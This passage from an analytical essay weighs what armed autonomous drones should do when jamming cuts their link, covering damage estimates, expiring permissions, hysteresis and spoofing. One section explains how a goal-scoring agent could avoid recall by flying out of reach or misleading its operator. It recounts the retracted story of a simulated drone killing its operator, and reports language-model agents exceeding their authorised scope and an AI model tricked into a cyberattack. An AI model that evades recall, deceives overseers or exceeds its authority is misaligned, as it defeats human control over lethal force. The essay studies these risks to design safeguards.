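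Operators' limited time is another argument for autonomy. Foreign Affairs' *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* reports that about 3,000 Ukrainian troops work around the clock to fly reconnaissance drones, and that brigade command centres display as many as 60 video feeds. If one operator supervised 20 armed drones, needed 30 seconds to check each target, and all 20 drones found a possible target at once, the last drone would wait ten minutes for an answer. Mykyta Rozhkov of Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian manufacturer, told Business Insider that controlling the country's growing fleet requires a certain level of autonomy.

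This shortage is a reason to ask for human confirmation less often, whether or not the link works, but it does not settle what a machine should do when it loses contact. Origin Robotics, a Latvian company that supplies Ukraine, also presents autonomy as a way for small armies to make up for a lack of infantry. Yet humans confirm whether its Blaze interceptor should engage, and the drone destroys itself if it loses its link. Target lock also saves less labour than the argument from shortage implies, because an operator still has to find and mark each target.

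### What stopping costs

Stopping a mission when contact is lost can also get people killed. *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* says that a unit that can't keep surveillance drones overhead becomes extremely vulnerable. If an armed aircraft is covering a retreat and flies home when the link drops, the troops below lose its protection while the enemy is jamming them, perhaps to prepare for an attack. Enemy armour that the aircraft would have destroyed may then reach them. If the aircraft instead lands where it lost contact, the enemy may capture it along with its software and target list.

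A drone in its final dive can't really stop. It carries explosives, and without guidance nobody knows where it will come down. Flying on to a target that a human marked seconds ago may endanger fewer bystanders than an uncontrolled crash.

Other responses avoid some of these harms. Self-destruction prevents capture but leaves the troops without cover, while an aircraft that holds fire and keeps watching can still warn them if it can get a report through. Advocates of continuing are right that counting only wrongful strikes leaves out the deaths that inaction causes. But the Ukrainian hit rates measure neither wrongful strikes nor deaths from inaction, so they cannot show which default leads to more deaths.

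### The limits that Petraeus and Flanagan demand

Petraeus and Flanagan want machines to continue only under restrictions. They want commanders to specify before launch what success looks like, which actions the machine may and may not take, and what it should do in conditions nobody anticipated. The software should contain geographic boundaries, time limits, permitted targets and abort criteria. Humans should still decide whether to escalate and whether a strike serves political goals, and they should be able to redirect or abort a mission whenever the link allows.

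In one of Petraeus and Flanagan's examples, which closely resembles the corridor case, a commander lets autonomous systems strike enemy armoured vehicles moving in a defined corridor but requires human confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. When the link is down, nobody can give that confirmation, so the systems have to hold fire near those buildings. Petraeus and Flanagan accept that losing contact should prevent a strike there because the possible harm is high enough. They therefore disagree with more cautious writers partly about how many other places and targets should have the same rule.

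The limits also depend on the information the machine has. If doctors set up a hospital in a barn after launch, the stored map won't show the hospital, so the aircraft won't apply the confirmation requirement there.

The two writers acknowledge that the US military has not made the preparations their argument assumes. It has no joint doctrine for formations of autonomous machines, and revising its core doctrine normally takes at least 15 months. Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026) summarises a later article in which they warn that a planned $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare could be wasted without such doctrine.

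### Commander's intent for machines

Armies have long trusted people to act while out of contact. Under what the US military calls mission command, a commander explains the mission and its intent, and subordinates act on that intent when something unexpected happens. Heins argues that autonomous weapons must work exactly this way. By this argument, an army that lets a cut-off lieutenant keep fighting can let a machine do so too.

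Corbett's article of July 2025 shows how one part of commander's intent, the key tasks that a force must perform to reach its goal, could become the stored tasks of the reconnaissance drones described earlier. These drones search for listed vehicles after jamming cuts them off. Before launch, the unit ranks the vehicles by importance and can also load the positions of friendly forces. Each drone calculates a target's coordinates from its own estimated position, so an error in that estimate also affects the target's coordinates. After a drone regains contact and reports, the unit gives it the same intent again or a new version.

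These drones may carry weapons, and only the task list makes them return to regain contact instead of striking. Corbett acknowledges that the case would be different if the key task were to destroy the target, and the same method could then send out a drone to kill. He also writes that no single unmanned military system yet has all the abilities his scenario requires.

Corbett says that cut-off soldiers must be able to create new tasks that serve the original goal. His drone cannot do this. It carries out tasks written before launch, which Corbett chose because they are the easiest for software to handle. It has a backup plan but does not understand why the commander wanted the vehicles found.

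Suppose a lieutenant is watching the corridor at minute 40. Her orders are to destroy armoured vehicles, and nobody has mentioned farmers or friendly carriers. She would probably realise that whoever wrote the orders expected neither to be there, and she would hold fire without needing a rule. She also knows things nobody would think to put in an order, such as that her commander would rather let a tank escape than fire on the neighbouring battalion.

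A human is also more likely to stop after a mistake. In the Modern War Institute's *The Autonomy Papers* (2025), Jules Hurst points out that a driver who hits a pedestrian would stop immediately, while a self-driving car might keep going because it lacks the context to recognise what happened. The lieutenant would see a wrecked tractor and know something had gone wrong, but the aircraft's software might count the hit as progress.

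Heins replies that people behave unexpectedly too, and that armies accept this risk after training and mentoring them. He thinks armies can build trust in machines in a similar way, and that machines have the advantage because they all perform equally well and engineers can correct them all at once. But engineers cannot correct an aircraft that is out of contact, and machines with the same software are likely to make the same mistakes. Twenty identical aircraft might all attack a friendly column that one lieutenant would mistake for the enemy but another might recognize.

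Machines may still be better than people at the narrower task of recognising a vehicle. Bondar reports that automatic recognition helps crews who are tired, stressed or less skilled, and can counter decoys and camouflage that fool people. The lieutenant is better at noticing when the vehicle no longer matters or the plan no longer makes sense.

Lindsay (2023) argues that the complexity and uncertainty of conflict tend to frustrate ambitious military automation, and expects militaries to use AI more in settings with established institutions and procedures. Commander's intent matters most when those procedures have broken down, so it is a difficult model for a machine to follow. Even Heins wanted to begin with defensive weapons and recommended that the United States support a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.

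## The case for stopping until a human decides

An autonomous weapon that makes fewer mistakes than a person can still be more dangerous if nobody can stop it once it starts making them. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, bases its safety case for human control on this possibility. As a concession to his opponents, Scharre assumes that autonomous weapons work properly under most conditions and that armies can use them lawfully in at least some places.

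### How far a fault can spread

Scharre separates the chance that a weapon fails from the harm it can do before a human corrects it, which he calls its damage potential. A weapon's damage potential depends on its explosive power, its surroundings, its ammunition, its range, how fast it attacks, and how long people need to notice the fault and intervene. For a whole fleet, his reasoning comes down to roughly this:

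wrong attacks = wrong attacks per hour × hours until a human can intervene × number of machines

The total cannot exceed the fleet's ammunition.

Suppose 20 identical aircraft patrol the corridor with four missiles each. Friendly carriers drive in at minute 40, the software mistakes them for enemy armour, and each aircraft attacks three of them an hour. If the operators have a working link and need ten minutes to recognise the fault and halt the fleet, the aircraft make 3 × 1/6 × 20 = 10 wrong attacks. If the link is down and the aircraft continue until their authorisation ends at minute 120, the same fault causes 3 × 80/60 × 20 = 80 wrong attacks, which use up every missile. If an operator had to approve each shot, the attacks could end after the first one or two.

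Multiplying by 20 assumes that every aircraft has the same fault at the same time. Identical software makes that likely. Scharre gives the example of eight American F-22 fighters whose computer systems all shut down when they first crossed the international date line, a problem that testing had not revealed. A recognition fault may affect the aircraft less uniformly, since each one's sensors record the vehicles from a different angle and in different light, so 80 is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

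Shared faults also change the comparison with people. Suppose 20 pilots each have an independent 5% chance of attacking a friendly column, while their software replacement has a 1% chance of a fault that makes all 20 aircraft attack. The machines do better on average, with 0.2 wrong attacks to the pilots' one. But all 20 machines would attack together once in 100 times, while five or more pilots would make the same mistake only about once in 400. Scharre's argument carries most weight with someone who fears a rare disaster more than frequent smaller losses. The disasters he has in mind are the mass killing of friendly troops or an attack that turns a crisis into a war.

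Testing can make these failures rarer, but Scharre doubts that it can rule them out. He cites 0.1 to 0.5 errors per thousand lines of code after rigorous testing. At that rate, the F-35 fighter, with over 20 million lines, would contain at least 2,000 errors. Most would be harmless, but across a fleet the rest would have many chances to cause a failure. If a weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly unit it encounters, a million encounters would produce about 100 such attacks.

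Scharre's main military evidence comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements. People controlled the Patriots both times and failed to prevent either loss, but Scharre argues that they could stop afterwards. Crews put the batteries on standby after the first loss. The fault might well have recurred otherwise, because a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 the next day. The halt was imperfect, because nine days after the first loss an operator responding to a false missile track brought a battery back to readiness while it was in automatic mode, and it fired. Nobody can know how many aircraft an unsupervised Patriot would have destroyed, so this part of the argument remains a reasonable guess.

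### What an aircraft may do while it waits

An aircraft that must hold fire can still fly. According to *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, lands itself at an emergency airfield when it loses its communications link.

Scharre describes three rules an army could give an armed vehicle for when it is out of contact. A "fail-safe" vehicle may attack only targets that humans approved beforehand, and may defend itself only by jamming or other non-lethal means. A "fail-dangerous" vehicle may also use limited lethal force in self-defence, and a "fail-deadly" one may attack new targets it finds by itself.

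The fail-safe rule still lets an aircraft carry out a strike that an operator approved before the link was lost. If an operator approved a strike on a particular tank at minute 9 and the link failed at minute 10, the aircraft could still destroy that tank at minute 12, but it could not choose another. Someone who wants a human decision at the moment of attack would object that a bus may have pulled up beside the tank in the meantime. Scharre thinks limited self-defence may be justified, and he concedes that a fail-deadly rule may sometimes carry less risk for friendly forces overall.

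An enemy can still prevent attacks on new targets by jamming communications. Scharre answers that communication is rarely all or nothing. Capable militaries have radios that resist jamming at short range and low data rates, and those rates are enough to send a picture of the target and its surroundings. A person in a nearby crewed aircraft could therefore approve each strike. But this puts someone closer to the enemy, which drones are partly meant to avoid, and a strong enough jammer may cut the short link too.

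Scharre also responds to Heins's worry that an enemy might hijack the control link. He calls autonomy "a strange choice" as a cure for hacking, because cutting the link closes one route for hackers, but malware can still get in during maintenance, and the owner loses any means of regaining control of the weapon.

In 2016 Scharre found it unclear whether armies needed autonomous weapons for attack. Jamming in Ukraine has since made the need easier to see. But as ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation) points out, the loss of contact that makes autonomy useful also prevents a person from stopping a faulty weapon. ARI wants the law to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. Under that rule, an aircraft that lost contact while looking for tanks could attack only with a waiver.

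Stopping sacrifices the least before a war has begun, because no troops depend on the weapon's fire yet. During a tense standoff, a state might send armed drones to patrol a disputed area. Scharre warns that if a drone loses contact and is allowed to choose its own targets, the state has in effect let software decide whether to start the fighting.

### The humanitarian and moral case

*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that the user of an autonomous weapon launches it without knowing exactly what it will strike, when or where, because something in its surroundings will trigger the attack. This makes it hard to judge the danger to civilians in advance. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to a loss of human responsibility for decisions about life and death.

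The ICRC distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how well its user can anticipate what it will do in a particular situation. Better engineering may make a system more reliable without making it more predictable. The aircraft over the corridor might recognise armoured vehicles correctly 99 times out of 100, and its commander would still not know whether it would fire on an empty road or beside a family on a tractor. Narrow limits on place, time and type of target reduce this uncertainty, but machine learning increases it because the user often cannot tell how the software reached its answer.

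For these reasons the ICRC treats human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off, as an "absolute minimum". The supervisor needs to understand the situation and have both time to act and a way to do so, such as a radio link. Jamming cuts the link and usually the supervisor's view of the scene, so a weapon that keeps choosing targets after losing the link cannot meet this minimum. The ICRC notes that industry standards for factory robots, autopilots and self-driving cars already set strict requirements for supervision and shutdown.

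In November 2026, after states again failed to agree on negotiating a binding treaty, the ICRC called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, but only restrictions on the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The aircraft over the corridor targets vehicles, so whether this proposal would ban it depends on how much uncertainty counts as unpredictable.

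A recent case shows what the ICRC fears. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), citing a New York Times investigation, describes how a Russian drone with experimental AI guidance killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station and had no link to it in flight. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that they "selected a target category, not a victim." The drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The immediate cause was bad flying, so the case is little evidence about target recognition, and a human pilot might have hit the building too. But once the drone was in the air, nobody could steer it away.

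In a contrasting case described by Scharre, the crew of an American F-15E launched a guided weapon in April 1999, during the air campaign over Kosovo, at coordinates where headquarters believed there was a Serbian radar. The crew steered the weapon remotely using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer guiding the weapon steered it into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and no identifiable radar. If the video had failed 13 seconds before impact, the crew would have had only the coordinates, which gave no reason to divert the weapon. One case cannot establish how often crews make good decisions, but it does show that a human can use information that arrives long after authorisation.

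Better software could in principle recognise churches, but some opponents of these weapons would still object. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for turning people into data points that software sorts for killing. Campaigners argue that a machine cannot understand the value of a life and that a person should make the decision to kill and answer for it. *Crimes of Dispassion* raises a related concern about scale, which is that autonomous weapons make violence even more systematic. Systematic killing has been a feature of some of the worst episodes of modern history, including colonial wars and genocide.

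Heller (2023) replies that such criticism compares machines with soldiers who perceive accurately and understand rationally, and that such soldiers hardly exist. Real soldiers are often frightened or tired, and some are cruel. He also objects that critics imagine a weapon "deciding" to kill as a person would. In response to the second point, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) argues that killing in war has rested on human judgement, and that giving that role to a machine is a serious moral change whether or not the machine decides anything.

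Heller's first point remains a valid objection to the claim that people always judge better, but it is a weaker objection to the claim about responsibility. Supporters of letting the system continue can say that the commander took responsibility when authorising the mission, but that commander made a judgement about a type of vehicle in a stretch of land and never considered the people who drove in at minute 40.

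### A platoon leader's mistake

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) defends human judgement by describing a time when his own failed. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong position, wounding two Rangers.

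Ramos objects to letting software make the decision, even though a human gave his approval in this story and the mistake happened anyway. He accepts that software might have spotted contradictions in the reports, and he would welcome it as an adviser. But he argues that soldiers in close combat on the ground have to infer what people intend. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and software that matches patterns in an image does not understand the difference. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are simpler.

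His experience supports the argument that mistakes must be open to correction more than the argument that humans have better judgement. He learned of the error from a panicked radio call and immediately told his commander that the decision had been his. An autonomous aircraft that had lost contact could not have received that call.

### Software with a reason to avoid interruption

The problem so far has been that operators can't reach the machine. AI safety researchers also worry that software that plans towards a goal may have a reason to stay out of reach. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down.

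Suppose an aircraft's software scores its plans, with 10 points for destroying enemy armour and none for returning early, and estimates a 30% chance that the commander will recall it. Staying in contact has an expected score of 0.7 × 10 = 7, while flying behind a ridge where no recall can reach it has an expected score of 10. The software would therefore choose the ridge, even if it gave no weight to the aircraft's survival.

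An engineer could award the software points for obeying a recall, but the amount is hard to set. If completing the mission and obeying a recall each earn 10 points, the software gains nothing by avoiding a recall, but it also has no reason to keep its radio working. If obeying earns 12, the software scores higher when recalled, so it may behave alarmingly to make the commander recall it. Nate Soares and colleagues analysed such problems in *Corrigibility* (2015). In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) apply the idea to an invented scenario in which a weapon ordered to "defend at all costs" ignores a recall after tensions ease.

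These incentives depend on what the aircraft does by default when it loses contact. If it may keep attacking, the software gains three points by losing contact, but if it must stop, the software loses the whole reward and so has an incentive to stay reachable. Even with a stop rule, the software might still gain by showing its operator a misleading picture to win approval. None of this applies to a weapon that follows fixed rules and has no model of its operator or its radio.

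A well-known story illustrates the argument for stopping but provides no evidence for it. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator, and after it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower instead. Many news outlets reported this as a test. Hamilton later said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied running any such simulation.

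Better evidence that agents can exceed their limits came in 2026, from language-model agents rather than weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that such agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during security evaluations. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had shelved a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Those agents could write code and act across computer networks, which a drone's target-recognition software cannot do. They also did more than they should, rather than resisting a recall. The incidents matter most for weapons whose planning software resembles such agents, and are another reason to keep the permission to fire in separate software that the planner cannot change.

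### Missiles and mines

Armies have long used weapons that nobody can call back. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that this has been normal since the 1980s. A pilot fires a missile at a suspected radar, and the missile later switches on its own seeker and homes in. No human supervises it after launch, even if the radar is on the roof of a school. Horowitz adds that such weapons generally kill fewer civilians than the area bombing they replaced. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, also urges the Pentagon not to fixate on what an operator can do after activation, and to define the human judgement it expects throughout the engagement.

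Defenders of stopping answer that these weapons have far less opportunity to hit a wrong target. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and its operator has to aim it at a known or likely radar. If its seeker fails, the missile can only hit something in a small area for a short time, and the operator can choose not to fire another. A drone that stays in the air for eight hours has more than 100 times as long to find a wrong target, and it can carry several missiles.

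The Harpy, a weapon that hunts radars, is a harder case because it can search a wide area for over two and a half hours and its users may be unable to recall it. Armies have accepted it for decades, so anyone who insists on short flights has to reject an existing weapon or explain why it is tolerable. Part of the explanation is that a Harpy destroys at most one target and looks for radar signals, which people such as farmers do not emit.

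Mines are a poor precedent for a different reason. They can remain dangerous for years, so the only limit their defenders can point to is a fixed location, which an army can map and fence off. Even so, Bell (2025) counts anti-personnel landmines and unrestricted submarine warfare among the historical warnings about weakening human control. Scharre cites researcher John Borrie's suggestion that an autonomous weapon that stops obeying commands could create a kind of accidental minefield over a much wider area.

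Like the Harpy, the aircraft over the corridor can search for a long time, but it can also attack several times in the 110 minutes after it loses contact. Friendly carriers may look much like the vehicles it is searching for. The homing missile is a precedent for a strike on one tank that an operator has just picked out, but it gives little support for letting the aircraft choose the next target.

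## The case for permissions that shrink and must be restored

A permission to strike can shrink as the information behind it ages, instead of lasting for the whole mission or ending as soon as the communications link is lost. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, develops this idea for weapons in two 2026 essays for the Modern War Institute. Other writers have proposed parts of it separately.

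### Five kinds of rule

An army could build such a system from five kinds of rule, alone or in combination.

| Rule | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of time, area and target type | Attacks on places and things the commander never considered | Enemy forces just outside the limits escape, and the limits stay the same when the facts inside them change |
| Permission that expires unless renewed | Attacks long after anyone last checked the facts | An aircraft that can't receive a renewal stops attacking even if nothing has changed |
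| Human confirmation where a mistake would be worst | Unconfirmed attacks near places such as hospitals | Without a link, the enemy is safe near those places |
| A check outside the AI model | Attacks that the planning software wrongly concludes it may make | Extra hardware and testing, with little benefit if the check reads the same false data |
| A default on silence of abort, hold or continue | Abort and hold prevent attacks that nobody confirmed | Abort loses the target, hold uses up fuel and time, and continue gives up the protection |

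In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, proposes that commanders divide a map of the battlefield into cells and give each cell a risk level, a ceiling on autonomy and a time window. Each weapon carries a certified rating for the tasks it can perform. In a cell without civilians or friendly forces, a weapon with a high enough rating may attack a defined class of target by itself. In a cell that contains a hospital, the ceiling drops, and a weapon with a lower rating needs direct human control. The weapon reads each cell's limits from a stored map and checks the time on its own clock, so it needs no communications link. When a cell's time window ends, the weapon drops to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new designation for the cell.

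Armies already open and close areas to fire at set times, and Carey would extend those controls to cover autonomy. He thinks human approval of every attack is "effectively dead" in Ukraine, so he would have people exercise their judgement when they draw the map. After a wrongful attack, investigators could ask who classified the cell, when, and on what information. But this would improve accountability more than it would protect the farmers in the corridor, because the stored map would still show the corridor as empty when they drove in. Carey acknowledges that "the real work" is keeping the designations right as the battle moves.

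Expiry limits how long an aircraft can act on an old human judgement. Suppose its permission to strike lasts for 20 minutes after its last contact, and it loses contact at minute 10. The permission lapses at minute 30, ten minutes before the friendly troops arrive. If the permission lasts 45 minutes, it stays in force until minute 55, fifteen minutes after they arrive. The commander cannot know when the facts will change, so has to judge how quickly they usually change in that kind of place. A stretch of desert may stay empty all day, but someone may come down a road behind a moving front within ten minutes.

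A renewal can be a very short coded message. Heins suggested a receive-only antenna for an abort code, and the same antenna could receive renewals. An enemy who jams the renewals disarms the weapon, instead of leaving it free to attack as jamming an abort code would.

Confirmation by consequence reserves scarce human attention for decisions where a mistake would be worst. In the example from Petraeus and Flanagan, a human must confirm any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. A circle of that radius covers about 0.8 square kilometres, so four separate circles take up only about 8% of a corridor 2 kilometres wide and 20 long. But if the aircraft's estimate of its target's position may be off by 200 metres, the radius must be 700 metres to give the same protection, and the share nearly doubles to 15%. In a town, the circles could cover almost everything, and an aircraft without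 a link could hardly attack at all.

An outside check is meant to guard against software being deceived. Oktenli's June essay for the Modern War Institute starts with a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers tricked an AI model by presenting the operation as an authorised defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work of breaking into roughly 30 organisations. Oktenli concludes that safeguards inside a model share its blind spots. He wants a separate mechanism to decide whether each action is authorised, preferably anchored in hardware that the AI cannot control. On an aircraft, this could be a small processor between the planning software and the weapon release, with its own clock, map and record of permissions. It would also need its own source of position data, so that one false signal would not mislead both the processor and the planning software.

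Such a check can still miss harm that builds up over many steps, each of which looks acceptable. Sahoo (2026) offers one remedy in *The Controllability Trap*, a proposal for governing military AI agents. Every action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (irreversible). The software adds up the scores, and when the total reaches a budget set by the commander, the agent must pause until a human re-authorises it. In the earlier example of 20 aircraft with a shared recognition fault, a budget of one strike per aircraft after link loss would cap wrong attacks at 20 instead of 80, but it would also cap correct attacks at 20.

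Oktenli wants the system to wait a limited time for authorisation before a high-stakes action, and to abort if none arrives. He would let a machine collect more sensor data or reposition itself without asking, but a human would have to approve a loitering munition's attack near protected civilian buildings. One aircraft can therefore have different defaults for different actions, so that without a reply it keeps navigating but aborts a strike.

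### Bombers that turned back

During the Cold War, the United States made abort the default for its nuclear bombers. The air force's Strategic Air Command feared that a surprise attack would destroy the bombers on the ground, so it planned to launch them on warning, before anyone could be sure that the warning was real. The crews would fly to a set point outside enemy territory, then turn back unless they had received a coded order to continue and confirmed that it was genuine. The public came to know this procedure as "fail safe", and the air force later called it positive control.

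Under positive control, neither a false alarm nor a broken radio could send the bombers on to attack. But an enemy who blocked the order could stop an attack that the president wanted. The United States dealt with this mainly by building more ways to send the order, including command posts aboard aircraft, while keeping the rule that bombers had to turn back if they received no order.

The rule also made it easier for commanders to launch early, on uncertain information, because launching did not commit them to an attack. A commander today could likewise send an armed drone into a jammed area sooner, and with less intelligence, if the drone couldn't strike without further permission.

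The comparison is weaker for the strikes themselves. The bombers had fixed targets and needed only one short message to proceed, but a drone that finds an unexpected vehicle needs a human to look at the target first. Bombers could also turn back after a false alarm with little harm, whereas a drone that aborts its mission while covering a retreat leaves troops exposed. Positive control is much better suited to a single government decision covering a whole force than to hundreds of separate decisions about vehicles on a road.

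### Losing permission quickly and regaining it slowly

The bomber rule dealt with a permission that crews did not yet have, whereas Oktenli, in his August essay, asks what should happen after a weapon loses one. He imagines a loitering munition inside an approved area. Its datalink drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys confuse its sensors, so the software correctly narrows what the weapon may do. Then one clean position update arrives, or the link briefly returns. If the software restores permissions by simply reversing the steps that removed them, that one improvement could restore full permission to attack.

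He therefore proposes an asymmetric rule. When a mandatory condition fails, the weapon immediately loses the permission that depends on it. "One clean frame should not automatically erase thirty seconds of corrupted evidence," he writes, so to regain the permission, the weapon needs sustained good evidence, agreement from an independent source, new input from an operator, or a combination of these.

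*ARC-2* (2026), a compliance scheme for AI systems outside the military, similarly lets software reduce a system's authority automatically but requires a human-confirmed review to expand it. The reason is that too much authority can do irreversible harm, while a delay only loses time. In combat, a delay can also lead to deaths, so the argument for slow recovery is weaker there. Oktenli allows for this by leaving the exact rule to each mission. A short-range defensive weapon facing a mass attack needs to recover its permission faster than a munition flying near civilians.

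His other proposal ties a restored permission to the evidence that justified restoring it. Suppose the aircraft regains permission to attack a vehicle that its software has labelled track 14. Smoke then hides the vehicle, and when the smoke clears, the software detects a vehicle nearby and labels it track 15. Oktenli's rule voids the permission because the evidence concerned track 14, whereas an ordinary rule might keep it because the aircraft is still in its area and its sensors work again. Under Oktenli's rule, a new navigation fix, a different version of the recognition model or a change in the stored rules would also void the permission.

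This rule is too strict if taken literally. Oktenli lists the sensor frame among the things that should void a permission when they change, but a camera that takes 30 frames a second would then void it every 33 milliseconds, before the aircraft could use it. Engineers would have to specify how far a target may move, or how much the picture may change, before the evidence counts as different. If they set those tolerances too wide, a permission granted for an enemy vehicle could carry over to a friendly one beside it.

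Tying permissions to evidence could protect the friendly troops in the corridor, but only if someone lists the right evidence. At minute 40, the aircraft's camera and navigation may both be working, and if its permission depends only on those, it can still strike. If its permission also depends on a report less than 20 minutes old that no friendly forces are in the corridor, it will have lost that permission by minute 30, because no new report could reach it. Oktenli wants lawyers and commanders to review these dependencies before the weapon enters service, so they would have to think of friendly troops at that stage.

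### Flipping around a threshold

A rule with a single threshold can switch a permission on and off repeatedly. For example, software might combine its sensor checks into a trust score between 0 and 1 and allow a strike whenever the score is above 0.7. If successive scores are 0.71, 0.69, 0.72 and 0.68, the aircraft gains and loses permission twice in four readings, although its situation has hardly changed. Oktenli calls this permission flapping. It is dangerous because the aircraft could fire each time permission briefly returns.

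Engineers usually prevent such flipping through hysteresis, setting a stricter condition for regaining a state than for losing it. A household thermostat works this way so that the boiler does not start and stop with every small change in temperature. *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed*, Oktenli's description of a small robot he is building, applies hysteresis to autonomy. The robot drops to a lower level of autonomy when its trust score falls below 0.6 and can rise again only when the score exceeds 0.8. If the score falls to 0.58 and climbs back to 0.75, the robot therefore stays restricted, whereas a fall from 0.9 to 0.75 leaves its level of autonomy unchanged.

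The robot must also spend a minimum time at each level before moving up. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) explains the theory behind such delays, citing a 1999 result by Hespanha and Morse. A system that switches quickly between several modes can become unstable even if each mode is stable on its own. The system remains stable if the modes share a common margin of stability and it stays in each one long enough on average.

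The rover has a further safeguard that prevents more than two changes of level in any ten seconds. On a weapon, if the software lost a permission and regained it within a few seconds, and the sensors then failed again, this limit might block a necessary restriction. The limit would need to apply only to increases in permissions.

### When the enemy decides which readings look clean

Hysteresis helps against random noise around a threshold, but an attack can make bad data look good for a moment. Requiring several clean readings in a row makes a lucky restoration much less likely. Suppose the aircraft checks its navigation once a second during an attack, and each reading looks clean with probability 0.2, independently of the others. If a single clean reading restores permission, the chance that this happens within 30 readings is

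1 − 0.8³⁰ ≈ 0.999, or 99.9%.

Now suppose the rule requires five clean readings in a row. Any particular five readings are all clean with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032. A run of five could start at reading 1, or just after a bad reading at any of readings 2 to 26. The chance of at least one such run is therefore roughly

0.00032 × (1 + 25 × 0.8) ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%.

The stricter rule adds little delay after a real recovery. If 95% of readings are clean once the attack ends, the aircraft gets five clean readings in a row after about six readings on average.

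However, the 0.7% figure holds only if the readings are independent. In practice, good and bad readings tend to come in clumps, for instance because a hill blocks the interference for a while. If 20% of the readings are still clean overall, but each clean reading has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability of getting five clean readings in a row within 30 rises to about 42%.

An adversary can break the assumption completely by pausing the interference for a few seconds. This produces a run of clean readings whenever the adversary likes, but five readings from one pause are one piece of evidence counted five times. Oktenli warns that intermittent interference can be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate. If permission returns too easily, the adversary gains some control over when the weapon may fire. It could, for example, keep the weapon restricted while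 its own tanks pass and let the permission return when other vehicles are in view.

Requiring 50 clean readings instead of five only makes the enemy pause for longer. A better test requires agreement between sources that one attack cannot easily affect together, such as a satellite receiver and a camera that compares the ground with a stored map. Waiting also doesn't help against steady, consistent spoofing, because the false readings look clean from the start. The weapon needs an independent source that contradicts them.

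### The sanctuary objection

If permissions shrink under interference, an enemy can protect an area from attack by jamming it continuously. This is the stop-switch argument applied to a weapon that loses only some of its functions. Oktenli replies that the enemy is already attacking sensors, navigation and communications, and that leaving the weapon with full authority doesn't defeat those attacks but only "converts uncertainty into permission".

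He also argues that the weapon should lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. A weapon no longer permitted to attack could still navigate, sense, track a target, relay data or return to a set area. Alternatively, a weapon might keep permission to attack some types of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, but need outside confirmation for other types.

An aircraft that can keep watching under jamming makes the sanctuary less useful to the enemy but doesn't remove it. If the aircraft follows a column of tanks, they are still safe from it while the jamming lasts. It may have to leave the jammed area to report the tanks, as Corbett's reconnaissance drones do, and the tanks may have moved by then. Better tracking does little to help troops who need the tanks destroyed within five minutes.

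Letting some target types remain open to attack is a stronger answer, but it brings this position closer to continuing by default. If the required evidence comes only from onboard sensors, jamming the radio changes nothing, and the aircraft may keep attacking for its full two hours. If the evidence must include a recent message from the commander, any long silence ends the attack. Both designs follow Oktenli's principle, so whether the aircraft attacks or holds fire depends on what evidence the commander requires for each type of target. Good sensor data may be enough for attacking a ship on an empty stretch of ocean, while attacking an armoured vehicle on a road that friendly forces might use may require a recent report of where those forces are.

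Sahoo recognises the same weakness in his own scheme and calls it "denial-of-governance". An enemy can feed a system anomalous data to make control look worse than it is, and so force the system into a restricted mode without attacking the machine itself. He suggests varying the thresholds at random within approved ranges, keeping them secret and including such attacks in tests. Secret thresholds may make fine manipulation harder, but they do little against an enemy who jams everything. Random thresholds also make it harder for the weapon's commander to predict when it will stop.

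### Command by intent or control by score

Two proposals from 2026 show how differently a machine could respond when it receives no human response. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that militaries should stop trying to control autonomous machines closely and instead command them as they command people, by stating intent and setting limits. Its example is a fictional ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to surgery.

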